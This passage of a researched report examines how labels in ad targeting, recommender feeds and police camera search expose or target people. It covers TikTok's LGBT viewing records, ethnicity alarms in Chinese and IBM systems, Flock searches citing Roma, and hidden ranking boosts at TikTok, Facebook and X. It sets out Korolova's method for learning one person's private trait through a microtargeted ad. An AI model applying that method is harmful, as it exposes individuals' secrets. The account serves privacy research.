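The Dutch and French rulings sharpen the conflict, since a company can't monitor job adverts for gender bias without data on gender. Many people give their gender when they sign up, but data on ethnicity is harder to get. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected its own algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze must prevent the discrimination (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*). To check whether a fix works, Breeze needs some way of telling which users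 are dark-skinned, and many people would not want a dating app to record that.

A reasonable compromise is to let an operator estimate the attribute for measurement, provided it reports only totals and keeps the estimates from advertisers and the people who design the menus. The company under examination would still hold sensitive estimates, which is a good reason to have an independent body run the calculation.

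Age creates a different incentive, because the DSA's ban on profiled adverts applies only when a platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. A platform that learns less about its users' ages therefore has to apply the ban to fewer of them.

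## Can concept labels be used to identify and watch people?

The estimates of race and sex that an operator needs to measure bias are also sensitive records about people, as are many of the labels in an interest list or on an advertiser's menu. These records create two risks. Someone may learn which labels a company has attached to a particular person, or someone may type a description into a system whose items are people and get back everyone who fits it.

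### Learning one person's secret by buying an advert

Advertisers choose labels without seeing the names of the people who carry them, but this doesn't always protect those people. Korolova (2010), in *Privacy violations using microtargeted ads*, tested that protection on Facebook and got past it.

Each label an advertiser adds makes the audience smaller. Someone who already knows enough ordinary facts about a person can narrow the audience to that person alone, then add one private trait. The advert then reaches either that person or nobody, so Facebook's routine campaign report reveals whether the person has the trait. *Abuse of social advertising systems*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian university IIT Kharagpur, lists age, sexual orientation and interests shared only with friends among the facts that could be exposed.

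Anyone could buy an advert, so third parties had the control. Korolova showed that the method worked, but not that anyone had used it against a victim. Korolova told Facebook about it on July 13, 2010, and a week later the company launched a change that made the attack harder. The journal version, Korolova (2011), describes a system meant to protect privacy "but without rigorous privacy guarantees". For example, a minimum audience size stops the simplest version of the attack but not necessarily cleverer ones.

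Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) found that an advertiser could still show an advert to one chosen person without that person knowing that nobody else was seeing it. Facebook has since removed thousands of targeting options, so there are fewer sensitive labels an advertiser could test a person for. No public study from 2026 appears to have repeated the attack, so it is unclear how well Meta's current system resists it.

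### TikTok's record of who watched LGBT videos

An operator doesn't need a trick to identify people by concept label because it already holds the labels. *TikTok Tracked Users Who Watched Gay Content, Prompting Employee Complaints* (Wells and Tau, *Wall Street Journal*, May 6, 2023) reported that TikTok had logged which users watched LGBT content.

TikTok sorted videos into topics, including "LGBT", and an internal dashboard showed employees the ID numbers of users who had watched the videos in a topic, according to The Advocate's *TikTok Tracked When Users Watched Gay Content*. Employees could therefore use the labels on videos to label the people who watched them, although TikTok doesn't ask users about their sexual orientation. Any platform that tags videos by topic and stores viewing histories could produce the same kind of list, even if it tags videos only to offer users topic sliders.

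To increase engagement, TikTok kept records of users who watched LGBTQ+ content. Staff in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia complained about the records in 2020 and 2021. They feared that colleagues might pass the data to outsiders or that someone could use it for blackmail, Tubefilter reports, though other employees argued for collecting it. In PinkNews' *TikTok kept list of users who watched LGBTQ+ content, former employees say* (2023), one former employee said that workers in China could see the data and sometimes decided who else could see it.

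TikTok confirmed that the dashboard had existed and said that only authorised employees could use it. The company deleted it in 2022 but moved the data to its US unit, where fewer employees can see it, according to GCN's *TikTok kept record of users who watched LGBTQ+ content, former employees say* (2023). The account of access from China comes from former staff. Employees feared blackmail, but none of these reports describes a case of it.

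TikTok also said that the data showed interests and "isn't necessarily a sign of someone's identity". Facebook had defended its "ethnic affinity" label in almost the same way. The distinction is correct. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5,000 of 100,000 users are gay, and that half of them and 3% of everyone else watch enough LGBT videos to appear on the list. The list then contains 2,500 gay users and 2,850 others, so most people on it are not gay.

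But a person on the list has a 47% chance of being gay, up from 5%. That may be enough for a blackmailer, or for the police in a country that criminalises homosexuality. The 2,850 people wrongly included on the list face the same danger.

The US government later made a broader allegation in a July 2024 court filing: that a search tool in Lark, the company's internal communication system, let staff in the United States and China gather information on users' views on subjects such as abortion and religion (Fortune, 2024). There appears to be no later public account of whether TikTok still holds the older viewing records.

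### What a feed or an interest list gives away

Someone can also learn about a person's interests without any access to the company's data, because the recommendations themselves are evidence. In Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok experiment, betting videos made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts that watched them and 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. Suppose that one user in a hundred watches betting videos that keenly, and that someone glancing at a user's phone counts three betting videos out of ten. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the user is one of the keen watchers:

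odds = (1/99) × (0.445/0.015)³ × (0.555/0.985)⁷ ≈ 4.8

The probability rises from 1% to about 83%. The true figure is probably lower, because similar videos often arrive in clusters. Even so, a partner could learn a lot from a minute of looking.

Adverts can reveal interests in the same way. In the 2014 experiments on Google's ad settings, visits to websites about substance abuse changed the adverts that followed but left the visitor nothing to delete on the settings page. Someone who shared the computer could have noticed those adverts.

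An interest list makes it easier to learn about someone because it puts the system's inferences about them into words. Instagram lets people post their Your Algorithm list to their own story, which is harmless for interests like "running" and "pottery". A user can leave out an awkward topic, but friends who have all posted their lists may wonder why one person won't. Pressure to share is harder to resist from a jealous partner who wants to see the panel, or an employer who asks a job applicant for a screenshot.

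A court could ask for more data than the panel shows. Meta stores the topics a person removes separately from the ones it infers, so someone who deletes "gambling" may leave a record of having done so. In a custody dispute, one parent could cite that record as proof of a gambling problem, and the other as proof of an effort to stop.

These harms are possible, but no public case appears to describe a court or an employer obtaining one of the new interest lists. Courts have long been able to demand browsing histories. A lawyer needs time and expertise to interpret a history, but anyone can read a list of interests, including the roughly 11.5% that users told Meta were wrong.

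### IBM's search by skin colour

In all these cases, the system was meant to find posts or sell adverts, and it revealed information about people as a side effect. Police video search looks for people directly.

The New York Police Department (NYPD) began using IBM's video software in 2010. The software captured still images of people and labeled them with details such as clothing colour, so officers could search hours of footage for someone in a red shirt. Type Investigations (2018), reporting with The Intercept, found that IBM had used the department's footage to develop further searches by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. By 2012, researchers were working with close-up images of New Yorkers on the street and at subway turnstiles.

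The department said it had turned down the skin-tone search and told its testers not to use it. It had licences for 512 cameras and said it tested the software on fewer than fifty. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher who worked on the project, called this account misleading and said IBM would not have explored the feature if the police had said they didn't want it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a customer can show interest in a feature and later refuse it.

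IBM released some of the body searches in 2013 and added ethnicity tags, including "Asian", "Black" and "White", in 2017. The NYPD says it rejected that version and stopped using the program in 2016. Other customers used the searches, including campus police at California State University, Northridge, who said that searching by features such as clothing, hair colour and skin tone had helped them find two suspects in a sexual assault case. Their chief also said that cameras running the software covered a route and a building where people gathered to protest.

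The NYPD knew of no arrest or prosecution in which the software had played a part. Lawyers feared racial profiling through the software, but the reporting doesn't identify anyone whom officers stopped because of it. The documented harm in New York is therefore that IBM collected people's images for product development without telling them.

IBM had also sold the software in 2012 to Davao City in the Philippines, where police used it in drug enforcement, according to Type Investigations (2019). Human Rights Watch had already found evidence that the city's law enforcement appeared complicit in death squads that targeted alleged drug dealers. The reporting doesn't show that the software picked out anyone the squads killed.

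On April 23, 2019, IBM withdrew the product without a replacement. It did not explain the decision, but the surveillance trade publication IPVM suggested poor sales and the press coverage as reasons.

### Ethnic-minority detection in Chinese camera systems

Companies in China built an alarm to detect Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential test report from January 2018 that IPVM found on Huawei's public website. Huawei had tested Megvii's face recognition software on its own equipment, and the report lists a "Uyghur alert" among the basic functions that passed.

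Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it, and said the work was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups. China's foreign ministry called the report slander and said China went no further than countries in America and Europe. The comparison has some basis, because IBM was selling ethnicity tags a year before Huawei's test. But unlike a search by tag, which an officer has to decide to run, an alarm goes off whenever a person of the chosen ethnicity walks past.

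The test report doesn't mention where anyone deployed the software, but IPVM had identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used Uyghur detection. It also found a camera on the website of Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, with "Uyghur/Han" recognition among its features. Hikvision has repeatedly claimed to have phased out such functions. Yet in December 2022 a county government on Hainan Island awarded a $6 million contract for Hikvision equipment that included Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023).

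Later evidence is more limited. OECD's *China's AI Surveillance of Uyghurs Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2024), an AI-generated summary of German reporting, mentions public tenders for software to identify Uyghurs. It also mentions reports that authorities in Shanghai and Chengdu were using cameras to build profiles of Uyghurs' movements.

These documents show that companies built the function and that public authorities bought it, but not what happened to any particular person after an alarm. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that surveillance in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, was "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory", as IPVM notes.

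Newer Hikvision systems accept typed descriptions, such as a woman wearing a red hat. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, also describes a police tender in the city of Datong for cameras that recognise gender, posture and clothing. That description doesn't mention ethnicity. But a system that accepts free text may respond to descriptions not listed in any contract, so outsiders may find it harder to prove ethnic targeting from purchasing documents, which have supplied much of the evidence so far.

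### Typing a description into an American camera network

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. The network has about 120,000 cameras, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, and many police forces share their footage with others. Flock also lets users search by typing a description. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* advertises this with the example "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Flock says searches for people work only on video cameras, not on its plate readers.

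Police have used Flock's search tool to look for people at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, published in July 2026. Most of the examples are ordinary, such as "person on skateboard", but some searches mentioned the person's race or signs of political affiliation.

Flock says its filters return no results for certain slurs, sexual innuendo or a person's name, and TechRadar reports that some terms for race, ethnicity and religion don't work either. Word filters have the same weakness as the rules on Facebook's housing adverts. They check the word but not the group of people it selects.

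These typed searches are a small part of how police use Flock. Most searches look for a vehicle, and even those can cause serious harm when the match is wrong. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* describes the arrest of a writer who was driving a car on loan from its manufacturer. The Los Angeles police had reported a stolen plate as "34 DTM", leaving out two small digits in the middle, and the system matched it to the writer's plate, 34 10 DTM. Flock replied that its software had correctly found the characters it was given, and that officers should check the full plate. That week, police were tracking four other cars in Minnesota with the same pattern.

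### What the logs showed about Roma people

Flock's system prompts officers to enter a reason or case number when they search its network, and it logs the searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, obtained these logs and found that more than 80 agencies had entered "roma" or an ethnic slur for Roma people as a reason in hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025. In many of these searches, the officers listed no crime.

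The table shows how five of the departments responded.

| Department | Searches in the logs | Reply to EFF |
|---|---|---|
| Lake County, Illinois | 3, for a dark pick-up truck, across 14,467 cameras | Doesn't condone the wording and is looking into it |
| Sacramento, California | 6, across 12,885 cameras | The entry was an investigative lead; it has reminded staff to take care |
| Palos Heights, Illinois | More than 24, most across about 1,000 networks | All concerned one fraud investigation; it will educate staff |
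| Irvine, California | 8, across 29,364 cameras | The cases were organised thefts; officers could use a case number or another term |
| Fairfax County, Virginia | More than 150 | The terms came from existing case files and show no bias |

The ethnic words were in the reason field of vehicle searches, and the logs don't show that Flock's cameras can recognise Roma people. Some of the replies are plausible, since a department investigating one fraud could easily run two dozen searches for one truck. EFF counted carefully, removing one agency after learning that the word was someone's name and leaving out "Romanian" and most uses of "traveler".

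The replies don't explain the entries that mention no crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered the slur six times while using a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. Such a search could cover a whole group of families because of who they are. EFF also found about 400 searches with terms for Traveller communities, mainly Irish Travellers.

The documented harm is that officers treated an ethnicity as a reason to search, and that thousands of other departments whose cameras they searched apparently never objected. EFF doesn't identify any driver whom police stopped as a result, but it cites figures from Oak Park, Illinois, where 84% of drivers in Flock-related stops were Black, compared with 19% of residents. Many drivers in a suburb live elsewhere, so the share of residents is a poor comparison.

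### Can search logs prevent misuse?

The public knows about these searches only because the system logged them and public records laws let outsiders ask for the logs. From other released records, 404 Media found that local police ran more than 4,000 searches for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus, although Flock had no contract with the US immigration agency, ICE. EFF examined 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and linked hundreds of them to protests. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* reports that a sheriff's office searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy.

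Logs also help departments catch officers who use the network for private reasons. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, keeps a list of such cases. In August 2026 a South Carolina sheriff's office fired a lieutenant for allegedly making 62 unauthorised searches for a spouse and other acquaintances. The following month, police in Revere, Massachusetts, suspended an officer who had looked up a woman involved in a restraining order case with him.

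A search log helps only if someone reads it and the entries mean something. Tsui (2026), in *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock*, found logged reasons such as "LMAO", "WEIRD KID" and "Sexy". Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, reports 1,200 logs in which police gave loitering as a reason to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. Nobody stopped these searches when officers ran them.

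In August 2026, Flock made case numbers mandatory and added automatic reviews of abnormal searches, according to Hallelujah 95.5's *Flock Announces New Safety Features After Police Misuse* (2026). It also announced that it would cut the standard storage period from a month to a week. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, points out that data attached to a case number lasts longer and that agencies can still set their own period. The shorter period is the stronger protection, because nobody can search footage that no longer exists. It would affect police little, since by Flock's own figures about 90% of searches already happen within a week.

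Requiring a case number may deter an officer from looking up a former partner, but it could also make some abuses harder to see, because a number doesn't show why the officer suspected someone. Irvine's reply suggested using a case number in place of "roma". If every department had done that, EFF would have found nothing, even if officers had run the same searches. The field should require both a number and an offence, and somebody outside the department should check a sample of entries against the case files.

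Departments that review their own searches may also fail to see a problem. Fairfax County, which defended its entries, was an early tester of Flock's audit tool, according to Police Magazine.

### Does the witness-description defence hold up?

Police and vendors reply to these concerns that witnesses describe suspects by what they saw, including skin colour, and that officers have always looked for people who match. They say the software just makes this faster. The NYPD's spokesman argued that searching the area of a crime for someone who fitted a victim's description would not be illegal or improper. The campus police in Northridge credited the software with finding two suspects.

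The argument works for a search that starts from a reported crime and stays close to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness's description of clothing fits 1% of people, and that the software finds 90% of those people and wrongly returns 1% of everyone else.

| Search | People recorded | Fit the description | Software returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the scene, within the hour | 200 | 2 | About 4 |
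| Whole city, one week | 20,000 | 200 | About 378 |

A detective can check four people against other evidence, but a list of 378 contains at least 377 innocent people. The clothing description was also useful only on that day, because people change their clothes.

Adding skin colour would shorten the longer list to about 113 people if 30% of people share the suspect's skin colour. This would help the police, but every innocent person left on the list would have that skin colour, and a search could still match them by it next week, when they are wearing different clothes. Clare Garvie, a specialist in privacy law, told Type Investigations that characteristics such as clothing and height carried an even higher risk of false matches than faces, because many people share them.

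The defence therefore depends on limits of time and place, and on a real witness. The NYPD's reply shows that police can give up the skin-colour search, since it told its testers to use clothing and glasses instead. The Roma entries fail this test when they are not linked to a crime. The 1,200 loitering searches mostly look weak too, since loitering may not be a crime.

The Uyghur alarm fails completely, because no witness has described anyone and the system treats ethnicity as the reason for attention. Flock's "AI-powered watch list", which Wired's reporters found in the company's software, falls in between. An officer marks part of a city, and the system monitors video from that area until someone matches a description. It could help find a suspect who fled an hour ago. But the description "person wearing scrubs", TechRadar's example, could also flag every nurse who walks to work there.

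## What have platform operators done with the controls they keep for themselves?

Platforms don't publish a log when they raise or lower a subject, an author or a kind of post in their rankings, whereas outsiders could read the logs of Flock searches. Most of what outsiders know about these controls comes from leaks, lawsuits and the code that Twitter (renamed X in 2023) chose to publish.

### Where the operator's controls sit

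A typical ranking formula has room for two kinds of operator control:

score = (w₁ × chance of a like + w₂ × chance of a reply + …) × multipliers

The ranking model predicts how likely a viewer is to respond to a post, such as by liking it or replying. The operator sets the weights, which determine how much a reply counts compared with a like, and the multipliers, which raise or lower the scores of whole categories of post. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces both through the code that X released in 2025. By default, that code multiplies the score of a reply by 0.75 and the score of a post from an account the viewer doesn't follow by another 0.75, so a reply from such an account keeps about 56% of its score. The operator can also bypass the formula by filtering a post out or placing it in the feed directly.

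These settings also determine how much effect users' own controls have. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the weights Twitter published in 2023 gave negative feedback such as "not interested" a lot of influence. Users could therefore improve their feeds by tapping the button. But platforms change such weights often, and Twitter updated its published list within days.

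### Which videos and faces TikTok promoted

In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* reported that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could push a chosen video into people's feeds. Staff could set the number of views the video would get, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. They often used this "heating" to court influencers and brands.

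According to internal documents, heated videos made up 1% to 2% of the videos people saw each day. TikTok told eMarketer that only a few people in the United States could approve heating there, and that it covered about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds (*TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven*, 2023). Both figures could be true if TikTok's is a share of videos and the documents' is a share of views. In that case, a heated video got roughly 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. If both are shares of views, they contradict each other.

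Platforms sometimes promote content by hand openly. TikTok, Google and Meta have all worked with public health groups to circulate accurate information, and platforms normally disclose such boosts, as YPulse's *TikTok’s employees are using a secret “heating” button to enhance viral videos* (2023) notes. With heating, viewers couldn't tell whether TikTok had chosen a video for business reasons or to suit their tastes. If they watched a heated video to the end, the system may even have counted that as a sign of interest.

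TikTok has also limited the reach of some people's videos. In 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* published internal rules for keeping videos out of the For You feed. The grounds included dwarfism, an "abnormal body shape", "too many wrinkles", slums and a crack in the wall of someone's home. Pretty rural scenery could be exempt. The stated reason for the rules was that the excluded videos could put off new users.

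A TikTok spokesperson called the rules an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying and said the company had already stopped using them. The Intercept's sources said the rules were in use until at least late 2019. The document contains no mention of bullying, so its wording is better evidence of the motive than the spokesperson's explanation.

NPR's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) reports an allegation from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok. State investigators wrote that TikTok changed its algorithm to show fewer "not attractive subjects" after an internal report found many of them in the main feed. TikTok replied that the material quoted outdated documents out of context. If the allegation is right, TikTok had some way of scoring attractiveness, which companies would probably not want to offer users as a labeled control.

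### Facebook's five points for an emoji

Some operator controls look routine. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" as five likes, because choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping like. Nieman Lab (2021) summarises the reporting, which drew on documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In simplified terms, a post with 30 angry reactions scored 150 and ranked above a post with 100 likes.

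One Facebook employee asked whether giving weight to "angry" reactions when ranking posts would favour controversial ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When Facebook finally set the "angry" weight to zero, people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the platform didn't fall.

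Critics of the coverage object that Facebook never singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stresses that the extra weight, five points per reaction, applied to all five new reactions, and the Cato Institute adds that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook set out to spread rage, but it doesn't change what happened when the company removed the weight from "angry".

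Facebook could demote a post that its systems judged harmful by halving its score, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a few had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote. A limit on how high in the feed such posts could appear would have avoided this problem.

### Boosting Elon Musk's posts

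In February 2023, a Super Bowl tweet by Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous autumn, got about 9.1 million views, while President Biden's tweet about the game got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that roughly 80 people then worked to increase the reach of Musk's posts. They multiplied the posts' scores by 1,000 and exempted them from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", though it applied only to Musk. Twitter later lowered the factor but kept a boost.

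Musk called Platformer's article "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee", according to Fortune (2023). Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* reproduces a tweet in which he said that six months of likes and views disproved the claim, but also mentioned a bug. Users saw the flood of his posts, and Musk joked about it, but the reported 1,000-fold boost rests on Platformer's sources.

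Twitter may have had a fault to fix, since Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as some engineers expected, but a repair would have applied to every account with the same fault.

The following month Platformer reported that Twitter had been giving extra visibility to a list of 35 prominent accounts, including those of Musk, the basketball player LeBron James and the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to Fortune (2023), the list began as a way to see whether changes to the ranking affected how people interacted with certain accounts.

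### The author labels in Twitter's code

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. The code sorted authors into categories, including Democrat, Republican, "power user" and Elon Musk (Capelouto, 2023, *Elon Musk’s tweets get their own category in Twitter’s algorithm*). An engineering manager said the Musk category was "only for stats tracking purposes". Executives said the party labels were old and had helped Twitter check whether it promoted one group more than another. Musk said they shouldn't be there and ordered their removal.

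The code is consistent with this explanation. The lines that fosspost reproduces in *Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm* check whether an author's ID number is on a stored list, but don't raise or lower a score. The purpose is also reasonable, since checking for political bias requires party labels, just as Meta's checks on housing adverts require estimates of race.

However, a label can affect feeds without changing any score. Messing (2023) explains in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that the counts went to Twitter's experiment platform, which the company had historically used to decide whether to launch features. In a hypothetical case, a new filter removes a fifth of misinformation but lowers the reach of the listed Republicans by 5% and that of the listed Democrats by 1%. Managers who want equal effects might cancel the filter, even if the gap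 exists only because one group shares more misinformation. Feeds would then contain more misinformation than they would have with the filter.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, wrote in 2026 that earlier versions of the code "directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts". Messing found metrics about Musk's posts in the code but cited other reporting for the possible boost. The published code neither confirms nor refutes Platformer's story. It contains no Musk multiplier, but Twitter published only part of its system.

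The code Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan warns against reading this as four times or twice the reach, because the effect of a score on reach depends on the user and the tweet.

Twitter's release left out much of what decided the ranking, including the trained models and the data. It listed the weights in a separate file. According to Bekavac and Mayer, that file counted a reply as 27 likes, or as 150 if the tweet's author engaged with it. Outsiders also can't confirm that published code is the code that runs, so when Twitter deleted the party labels from the public copy, they couldn't tell whether it had also deleted them from its own servers.

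### What X has released since

X still had political labels after Musk's order. In the 2025 code, X's language model Grok can attach 13 annotations to every post in the ranking pipeline, including one for political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. The 2023 labels covered only lists of prominent accounts.

A comment in the code describes the label as "used only for metrics tracking". Bekavac and Mayer traced the system back step by step from the finished feed and found no filter, multiplier or model input that used it. But they found code that can record how many left, right and neutral posts a viewer received, under that viewer's ID. The recording is off by default, and the released code doesn't show whether X has switched it on. If it has, X holds something close to a record of each user's political reading, much like TikTok's record of who watched LGBT videos.

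The audit lists 13 places where running code depends on something X withheld. All 30 ranking weights appear as zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. The code can filter out posts that Grok marks as spam, but it doesn't define spam. The multipliers for paying subscribers no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's verification status. Anyone could read the size of the boost in 2023, but any remaining boost is now hidden inside a model.

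The audit also found that X's release contains old code that nothing uses any more, including 36 settings that look like live gaps. An auditor who didn't check whether the code was still in use would have reported mechanisms that X had abandoned.

In January 2026, X released the code for a newer system that ranks posts with a model derived from Grok and uses no hand-built features. PPC Land (2026) found that the release included no weight values, no trained model and none of the advertising code that Musk had promised. helloai reported in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* that X published the code again on May 15.

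Wiedemann argues that this makes the system less transparent, because any preference is now inside the trained model. Musk would no longer need to tell programmers to favour anyone if the model had learned that anger keeps people engaged. Nobody can tell from the code whether that has happened, so the evidence has to come from the feeds.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) ran 1,120 artificial accounts on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The accounts saw 23.3% more right-leaning content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. They saw 6.1% less left-leaning content, though that difference could be chance. Right-leaning accounts saw 17% less left-leaning content, and even left-leaning accounts saw no more of it.

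This pattern doesn't prove that anyone at X adjusted a control. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* describes a study that Twitter published in 2021, before Musk owned the company. The study found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning news organisations more than left-leaning ones. Ranking by engagement may produce this lean by itself. X could help clarify the cause by releasing its weights and test results. In January 2026 the European Commission extended an investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

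### Did TikTok's US company suppress topics?

In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of TikTok's US business to a joint venture whose investors include Oracle, the software company led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days, users complained that the app was hiding videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Governor Gavin Newsom of California launched a review on January 26 (Reuters, *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism*, 2026). His office said it had confirmed some cases itself (Engadget, *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*). TikTok said a power outage had caused the problems.

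Eight academics tested the complaint of censorship on TikTok by comparing view counts for the disputed topics with those for harmless ones, such as recipes and the Oscars, across more than 100,000 videos. Views of every topic fell almost to zero at the time of the outage and then began to recover, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). A control set against one topic would have lowered views of that topic but not of recipes.

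This is good evidence against a broad block on political content in those weeks. It can't rule out the removal of a few posts, and the researchers had no access to private messages, where users said TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein". Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight researchers, said outsiders would notice a sudden end to all political content but would find subtle changes nearly impossible to detect. TikTok said it had not changed its algorithm, though the new company plans to retrain it on Americans' data. California does not appear to have announced a result.

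### Boosts and demotions with a better case

Operators can use the same kinds of control to fix faults in a recommender. *From Insight to Intervention*, the January 2026 study of popularity bias, tried to stop a recommender from showing everyone the same popular items. Its two researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the recommender's user embeddings. They then invented users who had chosen only from the most popular 10% of items, and others who had chosen only from the least popular 10%. For each feature, they compared the average activation in the two groups:

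d = (average for popular profiles − average for unpopular profiles) / typical spread

The system lowers features that respond to popular taste (large positive d) and raises features that respond to niche taste (large negative d), in proportion to the size of d. For example, a feature that averages 2 for popular profiles and 1 for niche ones, with a spread of 0.5, has a d of 2. If the largest d in the model is 4 and the operator sets the strength to 3, the system lowers that feature by 3 × 2/4 = 1.5 times its usual spread.

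The table compares this method with making the same adjustments to randomly chosen features. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least five people's lists. The Gini index is 0 when every item appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all the places.

| Items | Coverage, chosen features | Coverage, random features | Gini, chosen | Gini, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
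| Films | 57.1% | 47.5% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Beers | 30.0% | 24.3% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Restaurants and other businesses | 35.8% | 33.8% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The researchers limited the loss of ranking quality to 10%. The gains were substantial for films and beers but small for the third dataset, from the review site Yelp. On Yelp, adjusting random features worked slightly better than adjusting only those with the strongest signal. Two simpler methods also spread Yelp's recommendations more widely, but they lost more accuracy. All the tests used stored data, so they didn't measure whether people would welcome the less familiar suggestions.

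An editorial boost is harder to test because its value doesn't depend on predicting clicks. In Spišák and colleagues' example, an editor boosts David Lynch expecting many people to ignore the suggestion. Public-service broadcasters have the clearest justification for such boosts, since their published remits commit them to more than giving viewers what they already like. But viewers can't tell from a remit which programme an editor promoted today. A simple label on the recommendation would show them, and eMarketer suggested labels for heated videos too.

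The case for demoting harmful material is stronger, as Facebook's experience with the angry reaction suggests, but platforms often do it in secret. Narayanan notes that they increasingly demote borderline posts without telling the people who wrote them. Messing found a "Do Not Amplify" label in Twitter's 2023 code that seemed to be missing from the company's public policies. The usual justification is that spammers would exploit detailed rules, which is a good reason to keep a spam threshold secret but not to hide the fact that a category exists.

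### What made some uses easier to defend

Twitter and TikTok both favoured certain faces. Twitter did so by accident, through the software that cropped photos, and in 2021 it held an open competition to find such biases. The winning entry showed that the software favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin. TikTok instructed its moderators in writing to favour certain faces, and the public learned of this from a leak. Twitter's competition gave outsiders the evidence to judge both the bias and any fix.

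An operator's stated purpose for a control doesn't help much unless someone can check it. TikTok's spokesperson said its rules were a response to bullying, but their text was about keeping new users. The Kentucky documents show a similar mismatch over a control meant for users. TikTok introduced a default 60-minute prompt to curb excessive use, but its own tests found that the prompt cut average daily use only from about 108.5 minutes to 107. One project manager described the real goal as improving public trust through media coverage.

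Internal records also offer no protection if operators don't publish them. Facebook's data scientists had measured the harm from the angry reaction in 2019, and TikTok knew how many views came from heating. The popularity study is easier to assess because its researchers published the method, the code and the loss in accuracy. An operator using that method could publish the setting's strength and the change in coverage without exposing any user's data.

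X's political label is the hardest case to judge. X has disclosed the label and said what it is for, and the published code is consistent with that purpose. But whether the label is used only for measurement depends on a logging setting and on systems that X hasn't released. To check, outsiders would need X's production settings and a list of everything that reads the logs.

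## Who may adjust what under current law, and who should?

Outsiders can't make X publish its production settings, but EU regulators can require X and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives this power to the European Commission and national regulators (Council of the EU, 2022). Approved researchers can also request data for studies of risks to society.

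Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a law in force that requires platforms to offer adult users a setting such as "more running", or to act on one. Most existing rules limit what operators and third parties may do with labels, or let people turn personalisation off.

### What EU law allows each holder

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms' terms and conditions to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the app where the ranking appears. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which means automated analysis of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

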